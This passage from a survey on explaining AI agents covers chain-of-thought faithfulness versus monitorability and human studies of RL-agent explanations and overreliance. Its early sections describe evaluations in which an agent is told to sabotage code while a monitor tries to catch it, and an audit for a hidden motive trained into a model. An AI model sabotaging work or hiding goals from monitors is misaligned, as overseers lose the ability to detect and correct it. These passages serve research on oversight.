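Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that researchers shouldn't use a faithfulness score as evidence that an agent is easy to monitor, or the reverse, as they sometimes do. In one of their two studies, models looked for security flaws in code. The researchers found a direction in one model's activations that was linked to identifying a flaw. Removing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is some evidence that the written step was connected to the answer. But a jury of three language models couldn't reliably tell good analyses from bad ones, even when given the correct answer. The jury graded 42 per cent of the analyses correctly, whereas marking every analysis as correct would have scored 53 per cent.

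In the other study, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed because of a hint from an authority, but seven analyses of the activations failed to isolate a compact mechanism for the change. So the monitor worked even though no one had shown that the reasoning was faithful.

Both studies are limited. The jury had to judge whether technical work was correct, which is harder than noticing that an agent has followed a hint. In the hint study, a rule that used only the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the monitor may not have needed the reasoning. The general point is still sound, and Guan and colleagues give simple examples of it. A model that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4 has left out part of its computation, but any monitor that can multiply 2 by 2 can still follow the working. A completely faithful explanation in French is no use to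 a monitor that can't read French.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues provide better evidence, because they took both measurements on the same models. Training for shorter reasoning reduced NSG in most settings, but the models still acknowledged biasing influences about as often as before, except when the training shortened their reasoning drastically. Explaining a diagnosis can take many more sentences than the one needed to admit that a user's opinion affected the answer.

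Guan and colleagues conclude that monitorability is a better target for safety than complete faithfulness, which is too strict and may be impossible to measure. Monitorability is a reasonable target for a developer watching for known kinds of misbehaviour, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to understand a decision, because a monitor could predict the clock robot's route from a sentence that gives a false reason for it.

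### Matching the test to the level of explanation

The tests differ in which level of explanation they can check:

| Level of explanation | Example | Suitable test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activity | "This group of activations registers the crowd" | Interchange interventions, plus deleting the supposed feature | Mappings that create the match themselves |
| Reason for one action | "The main corridor was crowded" | Hint test, then attribution test | Influences that nobody planted |
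| Steps or plan | "The robot compared the deadlines, then put Ward 4 first" | Process evaluation | Valid methods that the experts didn't list |
| General policy | "The robot avoids crowds" | Prediction test, with cases that separate the possible causes | Rare situations |
| Goal | "The robot is delivering promptly while keeping its distance from people" | Only partial tests | Goals that favour the same actions |

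Existing tests cover explanations of plans and goals least well. Process evaluations use mathematics and physics problems, where experts can list the valid methods in advance. A delivery round or a week of travel bookings has too many acceptable plans to list. The hint and prediction tests above mostly concern single answers, so they don't show whether an explanation stays true over fifty steps. OpenAI's suite includes agents that use tools, but it tests whether a monitor can spot one behaviour, not whether the agent's account of its plan is accurate.

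The prediction test can also be misleading for an explanation in terms of goals. The hospital robot's two goals don't settle its route when they conflict, so the explanation could be true and still produce a gain of zero. A false goal could produce a high gain if it favoured the same actions as the true one in every test case.

Evaluators can avoid this problem by giving an agent a goal themselves. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, an agent receives an ordinary programming task together with instructions to sabotage the code, and the monitor has to detect the sabotage without seeing those instructions. The audit of Claude Haiku 3.5 went further and tested whether an auditor could find a motive that researchers had trained into the model. Both tests have a known answer only because someone chose the goal. If an agent picked up a goal by itself in training, engineers would have to list the likely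 goals and find situations in which each would lead to a different action. For example, if the hospital robot's goal is to keep its distance from people, it should leave the service corridor when the crowd moves there.

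## Testing whether an explanation helps people

An explanation can be true but useless to the person who receives it. The nurse may skip it, misread it or conclude that the robot is always right. Tests that use a language model as the reader can't settle this, because fatigue and waiting patients don't affect a model as they do a nurse. Researchers therefore also run experiments in which some people see explanations and others don't. The results depend heavily on what they measure.

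| Measure | How researchers test it | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Ask which explanation people prefer | The explanation may be false |
| Felt understanding | Ask people how well they understand the agent | They may be mistaken |
| Prediction | Ask what the agent will do next | They may predict correctly without knowing why |
| Fault-finding | Use an agent with a known flaw and count who notices | They may miss other flaws |
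| Joint performance | Have people and the agent do a task together | The agent may have done as well alone |
| Appropriate reliance | Mix wrong advice with right and record what people accept | They may be less careful at work than in a study |

### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Preference is the easiest of these to measure. Zhang and colleagues showed 32 people ten situations each from their simulated rescue task. For each situation, participants twice chose the more helpful of two explanations, first between a language model's text and a template, then between the language model's text and a human expert's. They significantly preferred the language model's text to the template, and they did not prefer the expert's text to the language model's.

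Readers evidently found the language model's explanations helpful, but nobody was asked to use them to predict what the rescuers would do. Since invented details didn't lower the ratings, a high rating is weak evidence that people learned something true. In a follow-up, five people could ask further questions in a chat window. They mostly found the chat helpful when the agent's strategy was poor and unhelpful when it acted sensibly. This is plausible but rests on 20 responses.

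*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) measured liking and recognition in the same experiment. The study recruited 200 people online and analysed the answers of 192. Participants watched a two-minute video of an agent that had to find a key and unlock a door, then rated a written summary and a set of HIGHLIGHTS clips of the same agent. Of the participants, 75.5 per cent preferred the written summary.

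Each participant then received summaries in only one form, text or clips, and tried to match each one to an agent by choosing from three short videos. Accuracy did not differ significantly between text and clips for any of the three agents, but for one agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident. One participant believed the text had revealed the agent's "code", which the language model had never seen.

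An explanation can also improve people's answers without being much better liked. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people gave more accurate answers about how several agents coordinated their tasks when they used a new kind of summary than when they used a separate policy graph for each agent. They liked the new summary only slightly more, possibly because the graphs looked like familiar flowcharts.

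The first tests of HIGHLIGHTS clips, which show moments when an agent's best and worst actions have very different scores, found a similar gap between accuracy and confidence. Forty online workers watched clips of Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training and chose which of two agents they would want to play for them. They chose the better agent more often after HIGHLIGHTS clips than after random clips or clips from the start of play. The opening clips were particularly misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, perhaps because the best one took more risks early on. In a second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS clips again led to better choices than random clips, but people were no more confident in their choices.

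### Predicting the next action

Madumal and colleagues divided 120 online participants evenly into four groups. One group watched an agent play StarCraft II without explanations. Another learned which variable each action was likely to increase. The third received causal explanations in the abstract form, and the fourth received them in a detailed form that added the agent's smallest individual actions.

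Participants watched five 15-second clips, and those in the explanation groups could ask "why?" or "why not?" about the agent's actions. They then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned nothing, so the maximum was 16.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Abstract causal | 10.90 |
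| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The abstract causal group did significantly better than the groups given no explanation or only the relevant variable. It got a little more than one extra prediction right out of every eight, compared with the group given no explanation. Participants did slightly worse on the half of the clips where they could predict the behaviour only by combining explanations they had already seen.

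Madumal and colleagues found that people who received abstract causal explanations predicted the agent's actions better than the other groups did, but did not rate their understanding of the agent or their trust in it significantly higher. The researchers would have missed the improvement if they had relied on those ratings.

Liu and colleagues found a much larger effect with policy graphs. They showed 163 online workers a picture from Mountain Car, where the car often has to back away from the hilltop, and asked them to predict its next action. Only 3 per cent of those without a graph were right, far fewer than the third expected from guessing. With a CAPS graph, 87 per cent were right, compared with 28 and 47 per cent for two earlier kinds of graph that had no written labels.

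The question partly explains the size of this effect. Participants matched the picture to a node and were then told the correct node, whose outgoing arrows showed what the agent does. The test shows that people can read a CAPS graph, which is useful, and that they can't easily read the others. It doesn't measure what they would remember without the graph. Madumal and colleagues' participants had to apply explanations of earlier clips to new ones, which is closer to the nurse's position when she meets the robot in the corridor.

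The evidence that pictures help people is weaker. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found that saliency maps of the objects in a Pac-Man game helped people predict the agent's moves no better than plain screenshots did. The maps did change what people looked at. In one scene, 75 per cent of those with a screenshot expected Pac-Man to go left, mostly because of a cherry there, while 60 per cent of those with a map expected it to continue down.

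### The cost of more information

If each kind of explanation reveals something different, showing them all may help people more than showing one. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* with 124 students who had no training in AI. The students spent up to two hours with an agent that played a simple strategy game, attacking one of four objects each turn. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing the agent's score for each type of reward, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

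At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack. They then saw what it did, along with their group's explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions. The researchers marked these descriptions mainly on whether they included four basic facts, for example that the agent tries to maximise its score.

Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. But at three of the 14 decisions, the group with both kinds was the worst at predicting the agent's action, and the group without explanations was the best. At one of these decisions, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. A participant without explanations guessed this simple rule, while one with both kinds tried to combine several factors and chose the wrong object.

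The extra information also took effort. People who saw reward bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

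The agent also had a flaw that participants could notice. During training it sometimes acted at random and damaged its own side. When it attacked enemies, its scores still included large penalties for such damage, even though it no longer acted at random. Only eight participants noticed, and all eight had seen the reward bars. This supports Juozapaitis and colleagues' experience that separate scores expose faults, but about seven in eight people who saw the bars missed this one, so a hospital shouldn't rely on its nurses to find the robot's faults from a chart.

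Saliency maps helped with other things. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to be destroyed, 10 had seen the maps. At one decision where the agent's own health mattered, everyone who had only reward bars predicted wrongly. At four other decisions, at least three-quarters of the people without explanations were right, so an explanation could add little. Anderson and colleagues suggest offering explanations on request, so that people who don't need them don't have to see them.

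### Several levels against full detail

Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2020), in *Are We On The Same Page?*, most directly tested explanations at several levels. Participants played someone trapped in an office building after an earthquake, with a robot guiding them out. The building had changed in up to ten ways, which the method grouped under five broader causes. The robot could report that the power was out and, only if the person still found its route surprising, add that the outage had locked one door and stopped the lift.

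The researchers compared this with two methods that gave all the details, one in a carefully chosen order and the other spread out over the journey. After each explanation, participants worked out the next action, wrote down what they thought the robot intended, and reported whether it was acting as they expected. The researchers had inserted some random actions so that attentive participants would have something to question. They recruited 68 people and used 54 responses.

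| | Several levels | All details, spread out | All details, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.4% | 86.6% | 77.5% |
| Actions questioned (3 of 36 were random) | 3.2 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Explanations given per scenario | 4.3 | 9.3 | 9.0 |

Participants also reported the lowest mental demand with the several-level explanations. The researchers had planted three random actions, and people who received every detail in order questioned more than twice that many, so they must have doubted some sound ones. But an average of 3.2 doesn't prove that people questioned the random actions rather than others.

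Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama describe the accuracy figure as the share of participants' responses that their method matched (51 of 54), so it partly measures how well the method had learned people's preferences. The experiment had no group without explanations. The several-level method also gave fewer than half as many explanations as the other methods, so a short explanation at a single level might have done just as well.

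Two other experiments suggest that leaving out detail does no harm, but neither tested whether people benefit from moving between levels. In Madumal and colleagues' study, the group given abstract causal explanations scored 0.7 points higher than the group given detailed ones, but the difference was not significant. Liu and colleagues varied the size of their graphs and found that the size chosen by their formula best balanced readability with consistent behaviour within each node.

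### When people accept wrong advice

Following an agent's wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting its right advice is called underreliance. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied both in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, using three datasets and an AI system about as accurate as the participants. In earlier studies, explanations had improved the results of human-AI teams only when the AI alone did better than both the person and the team, so people could have done best by always agreeing with it.

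Bansal and colleagues studied people and AIs that were more evenly matched, and in some cases the two together were more accurate than either alone. Explanations did not increase this benefit. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

Some arithmetic shows how both results can hold. Suppose a dispatcher approves or overrides the hospital robot's choice between two routes. Let r be the share of its proposals that are right, a the share of right proposals the dispatcher accepts, and b the share of wrong ones. Overriding a wrong proposal gives the right route, so the share of trips that take the right route is

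r·a + (1 − r)(1 − b).

If the robot is right 80 per cent of the time, and the dispatcher accepts 90 per cent of right proposals and 50 per cent of wrong ones, their joint decisions are right 0.72 + 0.10 = 82 per cent of the time. If explanations raise acceptance to 95 per cent of right proposals and 70 per cent of wrong ones, the total is 0.76 + 0.06, again 82 per cent, but the dispatcher now stops only 30 per cent of the bad trips instead of 50. If a bad trip can injure someone and an unnecessary override wastes only 25 seconds, the explanations have made the hospital less safe.

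An explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes mistakes easier to spot than they would be without it. A dispatcher can check "The main corridor is crowded" with one glance at a live picture of that corridor. "Collision risk is −2.6" gives the dispatcher nothing to compare it with, so the number may only make the proposal look more carefully considered. The dispatcher also needs time to check and a reason to do so. If checking an explanation takes longer than choosing a route from scratch, people will probably accept the proposal or ignore the explanation.

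None of the agents in these experiments was built on a language model. Supervising a language-model agent that books travel is harder than choosing between two routes, because the agent may make a hundred small decisions before it asks for approval. It also writes its own reasons, which are often persuasive. Overreliance is therefore at least as much of a concern with these agents, but how well people predict a game agent's next move is weak evidence of how well they can supervise them.

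### A study design for the hospital robot

The hospital could test its explanations with a simulated robot whose rule the researchers have written, so that they know the true reason for every trip. Suppose the robot takes the service corridor when more than six people are in the main one, and also between two and four o'clock regardless of the crowd. The second condition is a deliberate flaw. Everyone sees the same simulated trips, and the researchers assign participants at random to three groups:

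- **No explanation:** they see the corridors, the clock and the robot's route.
- **One level:** they also see a reason, such as "The main corridor is crowded" or "It is between two and four o'clock."
- **Several levels:** they see the same reason and can open the robot's goal above it or its separate scores below it.

The groups being compared must differ only in the explanations they receive. In *CausalXRL* (2026), people predicted a game agent's plan from a list of eight options. The control group could look back at earlier states of the game, but the group that saw causal models could not. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from the models or from the missing history.

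The session has four parts:

1. **Learning.** Participants watch 12 trips with their group's explanations, all of them true.
2. **Predicting.** They predict the route in 16 new situations, without explanations, and rate their confidence each time. Half resemble the earlier trips. The others are new combinations, including an empty corridor at three o'clock.
3. **Relying.** They approve or override 24 proposed trips. Eight of the routes are bad, and eight of the explanations are false. A button marked "something is wrong with this explanation" is always available to the two groups that see explanations.
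4. **Describing.** They rate how well they understand the robot, explain how it chooses routes and list any mistakes it makes. They also rank its priorities, a task used in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) to test whether people had understood what different agents valued.

The false explanations come after the prediction task so that they can't affect what people learn for it. The researchers divide the 24 proposals like this:

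| | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Good route** | 12 | 4 |
| **Bad route** | 4 | 4 |

The group without explanations judges the same 24 routes, which shows how often people spot bad ones unaided. A true explanation of a bad route ("It is between two and four o'clock", beside a picture of an empty corridor) should help people reject it. If people who see the explanation approve the route more often than the group without explanations does, the explanation has caused overreliance.

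Half of the false explanations should contradict the picture, such as one that mentions a crowd in an empty corridor. The other half should fit the picture but give the wrong cause, such as a low battery when the screen doesn't show the battery level. People can catch the contradictions by looking, but they can catch the wrong causes only if they remember that battery level made no difference in the earlier trips, so the second half tests whether they have understood the robot.

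Counting reports of false explanations isn't enough, because someone who presses the button every time will catch them all. A better score is

detection = share of false explanations reported − share of true ones reported.

Suppose the one-level group reports 50 per cent of the false explanations and 10 per cent of the true ones, while the several-level group reports 70 and 30 per cent. Both groups score 0.40, so the extra levels have made people more suspicious but no better at telling true explanations from false ones. An ethics committee should approve the deception in advance, and participants should learn at the end which explanations were false.

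The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. The usual approximation for comparing two groups is

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²,

where n is the number of people in each group, σ is the standard deviation of the scores and δ is the difference. With this n, the study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The intervals that Madumal and colleagues published imply a standard deviation of about 2.8 points out of 16. At that spread, 22 people per group are enough to detect a difference of 2.4 points, about what they found between abstract explanations and none. Detecting the 0.7 points between their abstract and detailed versions would take about 250 per group, and they had 30. Their study could easily have missed a real difference between levels.

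The hospital may not care about a difference that small. Suppose it would pay for extra levels only if they led to at least two more correct predictions out of 16. The study would then need about 31 people per group, provided the hospital's scores vary as much as those in the StarCraft study. A pilot with a few staff could check how much they vary. The researchers could also add a fourth group that gets a longer explanation at one level, to find out whether any benefit comes from having several levels or just from having more to read.

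These invented results show why the hospital needs more than one measure:

| | No explanation | One level | Several levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding, out of 7 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Correct predictions, out of 16 | 9.1 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
| Good routes approved | 90% | 95% | 93% |
| Bad routes approved | 50% | 70% | 40% |

The one-level explanation makes people approve more bad routes, while the several-level version makes them approve fewer, perhaps because they can open the scores and find a high collision risk for an empty corridor. If the hospital looked only at the first two rows, it would choose the one-level explanation, which is shorter and works about as well. The several-level version would lose its benefit if busy staff stopped opening the scores after a few weeks, so the software should record how often they open them, both in the study and on the ward.
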